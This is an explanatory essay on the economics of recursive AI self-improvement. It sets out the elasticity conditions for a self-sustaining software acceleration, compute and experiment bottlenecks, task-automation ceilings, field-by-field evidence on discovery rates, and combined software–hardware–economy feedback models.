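*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does not assume that better software supplies proportionally more researchers. Its condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to software efficiency) > 1

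The return to research, r, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each. The economists use a threefold yearly increase for both software efficiency and research effort, so r is 1.

The denominator is partly a guess, because companies do not publish how they divide their research spending, and it may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The economists leave out this growth because their figure for software progress comes from 2024, before the increase.

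**The response of AI capabilities to software efficiency** is about 6.5. The economists measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They treat the score as the natural logarithm of capabilities, so each added point multiplies capabilities by about 2.7. Across existing models, doubling training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They consider this the best measured of the terms, but the assumption is doubtful given the evidence that some gains appear only at large scale.

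**The response of research effort to AI capabilities** is the term for which they have "almost no evidence". Studies of how much AI helps researchers do not report the results in a form that shows what a given increase in capabilities contributes. The economists therefore calculate how large the term would have to be:

1 × (response of research effort) × 6.5 > 1, so the response must exceed 0.15

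Each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15 percent more productive. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and 4.5 successive 15 percent increases roughly double research effort. When r is 1, research effort has to double for software efficiency to double again.

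To see how close companies are to meeting the condition, the economists compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, a gain of 9 percent per point. To meet the condition, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold.

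The fourfold figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers estimated their own productivity, and the economists think it is very likely too high. It also concerns another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research, because engineers' work is only one input. By this calculation, AI development was not yet accelerating on its own.

That conclusion is uncertain because the 15 percent threshold depends on r. With an r of 1.4, the average of the paper-based estimates, the threshold falls to 11 percent. With an r of 1.9, the central estimate for language models, it falls to 8 percent, so the observed 9 percent would be enough. With an r of 0.5, it rises to 31 percent.

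The average over 16 points could also obscure a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest models would be raising it by about 19 percent per point. The economists think the response is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Another way to estimate the missing term is to multiply γ, the value of greater capability relative to more copies, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If r is 1 and γ is 0.3, that share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would fall just short. Both figures would change if a company could show what it spends on AI researchers and how much more research it gets from a better model.

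### How much room software has left

Physical limits will eventually push r below 1, and AI developers have already used up some of the easiest gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data, neither of which would help much a second time.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) is one of the few attempts to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become. It assumes that after full automation, efficiency could increase by 6 to 16 factors of ten (a million to ten million billion times) before reaching effective limits. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, which includes the contribution of new chips.

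The range corresponds to 20 to 53 doublings of software. With the λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, doublings shorten so quickly that even 53 fit into 19 months. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, 53 doublings take just under three years. If r stayed constant, an acceleration would therefore use up all the available room within a few years at most.

r is more likely to decline along the way, in which case it would fall below 1 long before software reached its limits. Suppose that r starts at 1.39 and falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit, while λ stays at 1.40. With 20 doublings of room, r drops below 1 after fewer than six, and progress peaks at 2.3 times its pace just after full automation before slowing. With 53 doublings of room, r stays above 1 for about 15, and progress peaks at nine times its starting pace. Neither case reaches the tenfold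 acceleration that a constant r produces in 17 months. The steady decline is an arbitrary assumption, but when r starts only a little above 1, a modest decline would end the acceleration.

An acceleration could also stall because AI researchers can improve only some parts of a system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a system with two necessary processes. If each uses half the computing power and AI researchers can improve only one, they can at most double the system's overall efficiency, even if they cut that process's computing use to almost nothing. Progress would then come in spurts, with each stall lasting until AI systems learned to improve the part holding it back.

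Forethought allows for these uncertainties by running its model many times with different values. It puts the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at 60 percent, and assumes that automation initially speeds up progress by a factor of between 2 and 32. In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 percent at least ten years did. These percentages depend on Forethought's own judgements about the starting speed, r and the limits. The starting speed strongly affects the results, since a high enough one could produce three years of progress in one year even if r were below 1 from the start.

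## Competition for chips between AI researchers and experiments

A company needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to run the experiments they propose. To test an idea for better AI software, researchers usually train one model with the change and another without it, then compare the two. The company can add researchers by copying a trained model, but each extra experiment needs its own computing power.

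### Where the chips go now

AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates what three companies spent on these runs. At OpenAI in 2024, they took about 10 percent of a $5 billion budget for R&D computing. The shares were about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their budgets when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

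If 2,000 people had shared OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion, each could have used $2.25 million of computing that year. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers. The same budget split among them would give each one $225 of computing.

Running AI researchers probably still uses a small share of the chips. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. If 5,000 people each used $600 a day, the total would be about $1.1 billion a year, or 2 percent of the roughly $50 billion that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. The true share could be several times higher, because a few heavy users can pull the average far above the median.

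### What happens when experiments are scarce

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is the computing power for experiments and L is the number of effective researchers. The weight α measures how much experiments matter compared with researchers at the starting point. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

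Set K and L to 1, give them equal weight, and then multiply the researchers by a million without adding chips for experiments. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.0000005) ≈ 2

A million times as many researchers achieve twice as much. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and output rises a thousandfold. Small differences in σ just below 1 matter a great deal:

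| σ | Output with 1,000 times the researchers | Output with a million times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The result also depends on the weights given to computing and researchers. Ho and Whitfill gave computing a two-thirds weight at OpenAI. With that weight, multiplying the number of researchers by a million multiplies output by 100 if σ is 1, but by only 1.5 if σ is 0.5.

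A company can also move chips between AI researchers and experiments, and σ determines which way it should move them. Suppose half its research chips run AI researchers and half run experiments, and better software then lets each chip run 100 times as many researchers. At a σ of 1, the best split is still half and half. At a σ of 0.5, the company should leave only 9 percent of the chips running researchers and use the other 91 percent for experiments. This move helps, but it can at most double the company's experiments, which raises the ceiling in the first row from 2 to 4.

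### Measuring σ from wages and chip prices

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They used data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company has a reason to use more computing per employee, and the size of the increase gives σ. If wages double relative to computing prices and computing per employee also doubles, σ is 1. If computing per employee quadruples instead, σ is 2, and if it rises by only 41 percent, σ is 0.5.

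They estimated σ in two ways, which differ in what counts as the second input.

The baseline version uses raw computing power as the input. It assumes that an experiment of a given size is as informative in 2024 as it was in 2016, so cheaper chips buy more experiments. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes.

**Experiments that grow with frontier models.** Here the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. If those models need 1,000 times as much computation, so does a useful experiment. The estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

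The same history produces opposite answers because chips became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computation falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. A fixed-size experiment now costs a tenth as much, and a frontier experiment costs 100 times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. In the baseline version, computing had become cheaper, so the growing share is what one would expect if it could replace staff. In the frontier version, the companies spent a growing share on computing even though it had become more expensive, which suggests that staff could not replace it.

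Both numbers are based on very little data. The regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year (though the years listed in the paper add up to 25). The headcounts include operations and product staff. Reliable wage figures exist only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, so Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites.

The least reliable data are those on research computing. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's research spending that year was closer to nine times its training spending, although the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year would not affect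 σ. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong. The frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The frontier regression also controls for training computation, which under a fixed ratio automatically accounts for much of the variation in research computing, leaving mostly changes in headcount to identify σ.

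Whitfill and Wu report that the results are qualitatively similar when they change the sample or the data. That is true of the frontier version, where every estimate is close to zero or negative. But the baseline estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. The last figure is below the dividing line of 1, though its standard error of 0.10 means that σ could easily be 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research output to rise about 300-fold before reaching its ceiling.

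One statistical result favors the frontier version. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should leave σ unchanged, but σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. This is weak evidence because there are so few observations and most of the variables rise together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

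### When software alone could produce an explosion

To see what σ means for the software feedback loop, put F in place of L in the law of motion:

growth rate of A = δF^λ / A^β

If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, the number of researchers is C × A, and Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth follow from how F responds to better software.

- If σ is above 1, abundant researchers can make up for scarce experiments, and F eventually grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if r is above 1, as it did when experiments were left out.
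- If σ is exactly 1, F is K^α × (CA)^(1−α). The growth rate is proportional to A^((1−α)λ−β), and r has to be above 1/(1−α). That is 2 with equal weights and 3 if computing has a weight of two-thirds.
- If σ is below 1, F stops rising once it nears its ceiling. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−β), which falls as software improves unless β is negative.

If β were negative, research would get easier as software advances, and human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. A σ below 1 therefore nearly rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, however many AI researchers the company can copy, provided that better software does not let the company run more experiments on those chips.

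If the company keeps buying chips, the limit on research output keeps rising. Research output eventually grows as fast as the computing power for experiments, and software efficiency grows at r times that rate. If r is 1 and computing power for experiments triples every year, software efficiency would also triple every year. That is close to several estimates of its recent pace, so the AI researchers would have produced a one-off jump rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

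### Cheaper experiments

The strongest reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, which doubles F whatever the value of σ. F is therefore proportional to A, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, even at a σ of 0.5.

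Efficiency gains do not let a company run more experiments if experiments have to grow with frontier models. Suppose a company's largest training run occupies its training chips for three months, and a useful experiment needs 1 percent as much computation. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a better model in the same three months, but the run uses as much computation as before. A useful experiment still needs 1 percent of that amount, so the company can run no more experiments than before. For this reason, Chan and colleagues think efficiency gains alone do not remove the bottleneck.

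A company could avoid the problem for a while by using its software gains to reduce the compute that models of the same ability need, instead of training better models. Its experiments would need less compute too. The company could then run more AI researchers, but they would be no smarter.

Otherwise it has to learn about large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that further research might improve the extrapolations. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, a company that can learn from experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale can run 1,000 times as many of them. But this is a one-time increase. For progress to keep accelerating, the smallest useful experiment has to keep shrinking relative to the largest models, roughly halving each time software efficiency doubles.

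Forethought also points to the past ten years, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the limit on progress, software progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no slowdown. This is strong evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence against values such as 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have partly made up for the lost experiments.

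### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast. Computing for experiments would grow as it normally does, and the copies would have extra chips of their own. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

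The first three columns of numbers below show how many times faster the experimental part of a project would go. The last column shows the overall pace of AI progress, calculated from each researcher's answers about how long several years of normal progress would take.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.5–3 |
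| 2 | 1.5–2 | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster | 2.5–10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 3–10 |

The researchers disagreed most about small experiments. Some techniques work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on their successors. Another pointed out that bugs waste few expensive runs, because companies usually try large experiments at a smaller scale first. The gains from avoiding bugs look larger if a "bug" includes running an experiment that answers the wrong question.

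They also disagreed about whether better experiment design would help much. One thought that competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as possible, because noisy results limit what anyone can learn from past experiments. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case better choices could help a great deal.

Fixing bugs and choosing better experiments would let a company get more research from its chips, but only up to a point. If four out of five experiments are now wasted, eliminating the waste makes progress five times as fast, and after that the company is short of chips again. Denain and Wu note that research also uses chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. AI researchers working around the clock could recover some of that time, but only until the chips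 are always busy.

The researchers also mentioned work that needs little computing, such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) and building better software around a model. One said a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does. Forethought argues that AI researchers would concentrate on whichever of these methods used the fewest chips, so σ should be higher for AI research as a whole than for the experiments that need the most computing. How far such methods can keep improving AI systems is unknown.

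The answers imply rough values of σ. The scenario multiplies thinking by 900. With equal weights and a λ of 1, doubling the speed of progress implies a σ of 0.5, and multiplying it by 20 implies 0.93. The second researcher's 3.3 implies about 0.64. Five people whom the interviewers found through their own contacts are a poor sample. The third researcher's numbers are also inconsistent, because multiplying the three gains gives at least 40, twice that person's estimate for overall progress.

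### How low could σ be?

Estimates of σ from the rest of the economy are fairly low. One study of American manufacturing found 0.7 between labour and capital, and Forethought has heard of values from about 0.45 to 0.87. If that range applies to AI research, with equal weights, the pace of research is capped at somewhere between 2 and 100 times its present level.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. Factory data cover changes in the ratio of workers to machines by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change the ratio of researchers to chips by a factor of thousands or more. The factory data also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Finally, estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within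 weeks.

Forethought's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it doubts that the most unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress is less than tenfold. It finds a limit below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. This guess is more optimistic than the views of most of the researchers interviewed. At a σ of 0.83, 900 times as much thinking makes progress ten times as fast, and only one of the five researchers expected a larger speed-up. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

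Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the overall pace of progress still differed widely in 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it observes, or about 40-fold. The author guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough. With equal weights, Anthropic's figure implies a σ of about 0.5 and a ceiling of about 2, while the author's implies a σ of about 0.74 and a ceiling of about 7.

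Data from inside the companies could narrow this down, unless researchers and chips increase together. The Rundown AI reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from AI agents.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving teams random amounts of labour and computing for experiments, with AI researchers as a cheaper substitute for human ones. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But doubling the researchers barely distinguishes between values of σ. With equal weights on labour and computing, output rises by 33 percent at a σ of 0.5 and by 41 percent at a σ of 1. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would work better, since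 output would rise 1.8-fold at a σ of 0.5 and 3.2-fold at a σ of 1.

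## Tasks and physical experiments that AI cannot speed up

The time that physical experiments take, like computing power, can limit research even when AI researchers are plentiful. Suppose a biologist spends half of every project reading, planning and analysing data, and the other half growing cells. If AI did the reading, planning and analysis instantly, projects would take half as long. A far better AI system could then save more time only by changing how the cells grow or reducing the number of experiments a project needs.

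This is an example of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When some activities become much more productive, the ones that do not improve set the overall pace. Tadepalli says this is why Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in a 2019 model of AI and economic growth, emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

### The ceiling from human tasks

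Tadepalli applies the same model to AI research. Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do (not the weight on experiments, as in the previous section), L is the number of human researchers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, research capacity can never exceed:

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The ceiling combines two gains. When AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work as before. In addition, unlimited AI labour means that the automated tasks no longer hold anything up, and how much this helps depends on σ. At a σ of 0.5, research capacity is the harmonic mean of the work on each task:

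1/capacity = 0.9/(AI work per task) + 0.1/(10L)

As AI work grows without limit, its term falls to zero, leaving 0.01/L, so capacity approaches 100L. If AI can do 99 percent of the tasks, the human term is 0.01/(100L) and the ceiling is 10,000L. If σ were 0, the ceilings would be 10L and 100L, because people would gain only from concentrating on fewer tasks.

The table uses Tadepalli's formula, with a σ of 0.5, to show how quickly the gains from extra AI labour approach the ceiling. All figures are multiples of what the human researchers would achieve alone.

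| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times L | 100 times L | 1,000 times L | A million times L | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 9,903 | 10,000 |

The value of more copies therefore depends on how many tasks they can do. The earlier estimate of 20 million AI researchers is 2,000 times the roughly 10,000 people at the leading companies. If those copies could do 90 percent of the tasks, research capacity would be 96 times as high as with people alone, and doubling the number of copies would add only 2 percent. At 99 percent, capacity would be about 1,700 times as high, and doubling the copies would add 71 percent. A company whose AI systems can do 90 percent of the tasks has much more reason to teach them the remaining tasks than to buy chips to run more copies.

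The formula assumes that everybody can move to the remaining tasks and be just as good at them, which raises the ceilings. A programmer can't necessarily run a laboratory. If nobody could change tasks, the ceilings at a σ of 0.5 would be 10 and 100 times L instead of 100 and 10,000.

### How fast the ceiling rises

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and uses 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work there is at each length. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

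Some of that progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. Counting only the software part, each doubling of cumulative research effort shrinks the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5. At a σ of 0.61, this raises the ceiling about 11-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress from slowing.

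Tadepalli's simulations suggest that human tasks are not the tightest limit on AI research. In 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, software efficiency was the tighter constraint 80 percent of the time. In 49 percent of the draws, both efficiency and the range of automated tasks improved fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and the model leaves out computing power for experiments.

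The estimate also relies heavily on METR's tasks, which people do at a computer. A model with a longer time horizon may be able to finish a programming task that takes a person a month, but it still can't handle a tissue sample. In a laboratory science, part of the human share could therefore remain however long the horizon becomes.

### What a research budget can buy

Laboratories already spend money on both machines and people, and they can shift their budgets between them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much more progress a fixed budget would buy as AI improves. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. Jones measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ (theta), equal to (σ − 1)/σ. The main examples use θ = −1,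 which corresponds to σ = 0.5.

In the United States and other rich countries, people account for about two thirds of research spending. Jones takes the remaining third as the share that goes to machines, although it also includes buildings and materials. The initial speed-ups are then:

| Change | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they now do | 2.25 times |
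| The same, but only for half of what machines now do | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over every human task, but are no more productive than now | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The figure of 1.44 is more realistic for an AI system that takes over no human tasks, because infinite intelligence would not improve a microscope or a particle accelerator. The figure of 225 is Tadepalli's ceiling of 100 multiplied by 2.25, because Jones also assumes that existing machines become infinitely productive.

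In the third row, full automation brings only a 2.25-fold gain because machines are assumed to do half the tasks at the start and to keep the same cost advantage over people. Giving a task to a machine saves almost nothing if the machine costs nearly as much as a person. Automation therefore brings little gain unless machines are also much cheaper or better than people.

Jones then calculates that AI would have to take over at least about half of human research tasks to make progress ten times as fast. At 60 percent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 percent about ten times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. With a σ of 0.5, even these systems could not speed up a field tenfold if they could do no more than half of its human tasks.

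A much smaller acceleration would still matter if it lasted. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year is a 44 percent increase, and Jones calculates that it would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years. But the table shows only the initial effect, and Jones agrees that the gain from a burst of AI progress would shrink over time where ideas get harder to find.

As evidence of how strong the bottlenecks are in practice, Jones cites an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found that θ was below 0 in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields and about −1 in the median field. But that study compared teams of people, so it doesn't directly show how well plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work.

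Jones also argues from history. A computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical analysis, which would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This shows that speeding up one task is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about σ. If calculation were only 1 percent of the work, making it a billion times as fast would raise output by just 23 percent even at a σ of 1, where there is no ceiling. Economics may therefore have sped up so little because its tasks strongly complement each other, or simply because calculation was a small part of the work.

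Measuring the automated share field by field would help settle this. Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system at the time could do 21 percent of them. At a σ of 0.5, an unlimited supply of such systems would raise replication capacity by at most 60 percent. The figure is out of date, but anyone can repeat the calculation with newer results.

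### What different fields wait for

In a brief comparison of fields, Jones expects enormous gains where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics and software design, and modest gains where experiments are a large part of the work, as in drug development and particle physics. By August 2026, enough public data existed to check part of this prediction. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for changes in the rate of discovery since the start of the year, whether or not anyone credited AI.

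Software security shows the sharpest rise. The cURL project, which maintains a common tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption, went from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August. About 42 percent of the new cURL reports and at least 46 percent of the new OpenSSL reports credit AI or an AI security company. Microsoft's products are on course for 2.5 times as many disclosed vulnerabilities as in 2025, but only 1.3 percent of the reports mention AI.

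In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities was 45 percent higher than in the previous six months, while the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit was 10 percent higher. More serious categories have also generally grown less. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap could still close.

Mathematics comes closest of any field to having no physical limits. The number of combinatorics papers roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Because a paper can contain a large advance or almost none, METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up beforehand. In 2026, AI helped to solve two of these problems and half of a third. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial functions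 can be reversed. The other problem and the half-solved one are on Ben Green's list of 100, from which mathematicians had previously solved just under two a year.

METR called this weak evidence of acceleration and considered the Hilbert and Millennium Prize lists too short to show a trend. Three solutions are too few to establish a rate. But the Jacobian conjecture was one of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale listed in 1998 for the next century, so it is hard to argue that AI speeds up only minor results.

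People still choose many of the problems, and METR cautions that even when a prompt is simple, training the model or checking its answer may have required expertise. Computer-checked proofs remove some of that human work. Whether the remaining human work slows progress depends on the goal. Hardly any may remain if the goal is a correct theorem that other programs can use, but people still have to study the proofs if the goal is for them to understand mathematics. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that AI would solve almost all current questions by the end of 2026 and that people would understand few of the answers.

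**Optimization**, or making programs and algorithms more efficient, shows no clear acceleration, even though it too needs little beyond computation. METR examined seven records. Stockfish, the chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, became 0.6 percent faster in its 2025 release, after gains of 8 to 14 percent in each of the previous three releases. AI systems contributed to the NanoGPT speed record five times, but their contributions are a fairly small share of the total improvement.

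Having few physical limits is evidently not enough to make a field accelerate. METR's possible explanations include heavier spending on finding vulnerabilities, differences in what AI is good at, and secrecy. Secrecy matters most for AI research, because companies have good reasons not to publish ways of making their models more efficient. The kind of target may also matter, since each new speed record has to beat all the earlier ones, while solving one problem on a list doesn't necessarily make the next one harder.

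**Chip making** requires both design and manufacturing. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software feedback loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. AI researchers could in principle do all the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips, and some designs would first need new machinery.

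**Drug development** depends on tests in living bodies, which take time to respond. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. They think it's too early to tell who is right about AI and growth, and note that experiments and clinical trials could hold back overall productivity for a long time. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize, but Benjamin Jones points out that solving this problem did not by itself make drug design much faster.

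AI could help most by making better use of each trial. Suppose one candidate drug in ten now passes its trials. If AI chose better candidates and five in ten passed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Even perfect choices would produce only ten times as many, and faster design would not shorten the trials. To get more than a tenfold gain, researchers would need to replace some trials, for example with simulations that regulators trusted.

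Better tools can also create work for people. Computers took over much of the calculation in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important research tasks, according to a discussion by the economist Bronwyn Hall that Jones cites. New instruments produce new kinds of data, which people have to work out how to use. In such a field, the automated share of tasks may rise more slowly than one would expect from a list of today's tasks.

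### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

Each field has had to overcome its own rising difficulty, but fields also supply each other. Better chips can run more AI workers, who can improve software, design chips or produce goods, and the income from those goods can pay for more chips. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their 2026 paper, describes a model that includes all of these links. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Whether they are depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each kind of technology, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI can do.

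If that share is the same in every sector, they calculate that it has to reach only 13 percent. A simplified calculation, using values of r close to those in earlier sections, shows how such a low figure is possible. The number of AI workers equals the money invested in chips, times computing power per dollar, times software efficiency. Suppose it rises by 1 percent, and AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector. Labour input in each sector then rises by f percent, which has four effects:

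- Producing more goods directly raises income, and so investment in chips, by f percent, once businesses have expanded their other equipment in step.
- Research on technology in general, with an r of 0.3 and a labour share of 60 percent, adds another 0.5f percent to income.
- Hardware research, with an r of 5, raises computing power per dollar by 5f percent.
- Software research, with an r of 1, raises efficiency by f percent.

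Altogether, the number of AI workers rises by a further 7.5f percent. If this is more than the original 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the last, so the condition is:

7.5f > 1, or f > 13 percent

Hardware contributes two thirds of the total. In this calculation, a percentage point of automation counts five times as much in hardware research as in the production of goods. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the ratio is about ten.

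In the same sum, progress in one sector can offset diminishing returns in another. Suppose AI does all software research, but r for software is only 0.7. On its own, the software feedback loop would die out. If AI also does 5 percent of the work everywhere else, the other sectors add 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, and the total rises to just over 1. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite, within six years. They add that if the total is only just above 1, it could take many decades to reach a singularity.

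Their 13 percent figure assumes that σ between tasks is 1, which rules out bottlenecks. If σ were 0.5 and AI never learned to do more than 13 percent of tasks, Tadepalli's ceiling formula implies that even an infinite number of AI workers would raise capacity by only 32 percent. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but they find that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, so 13 percent is at most a starting point.

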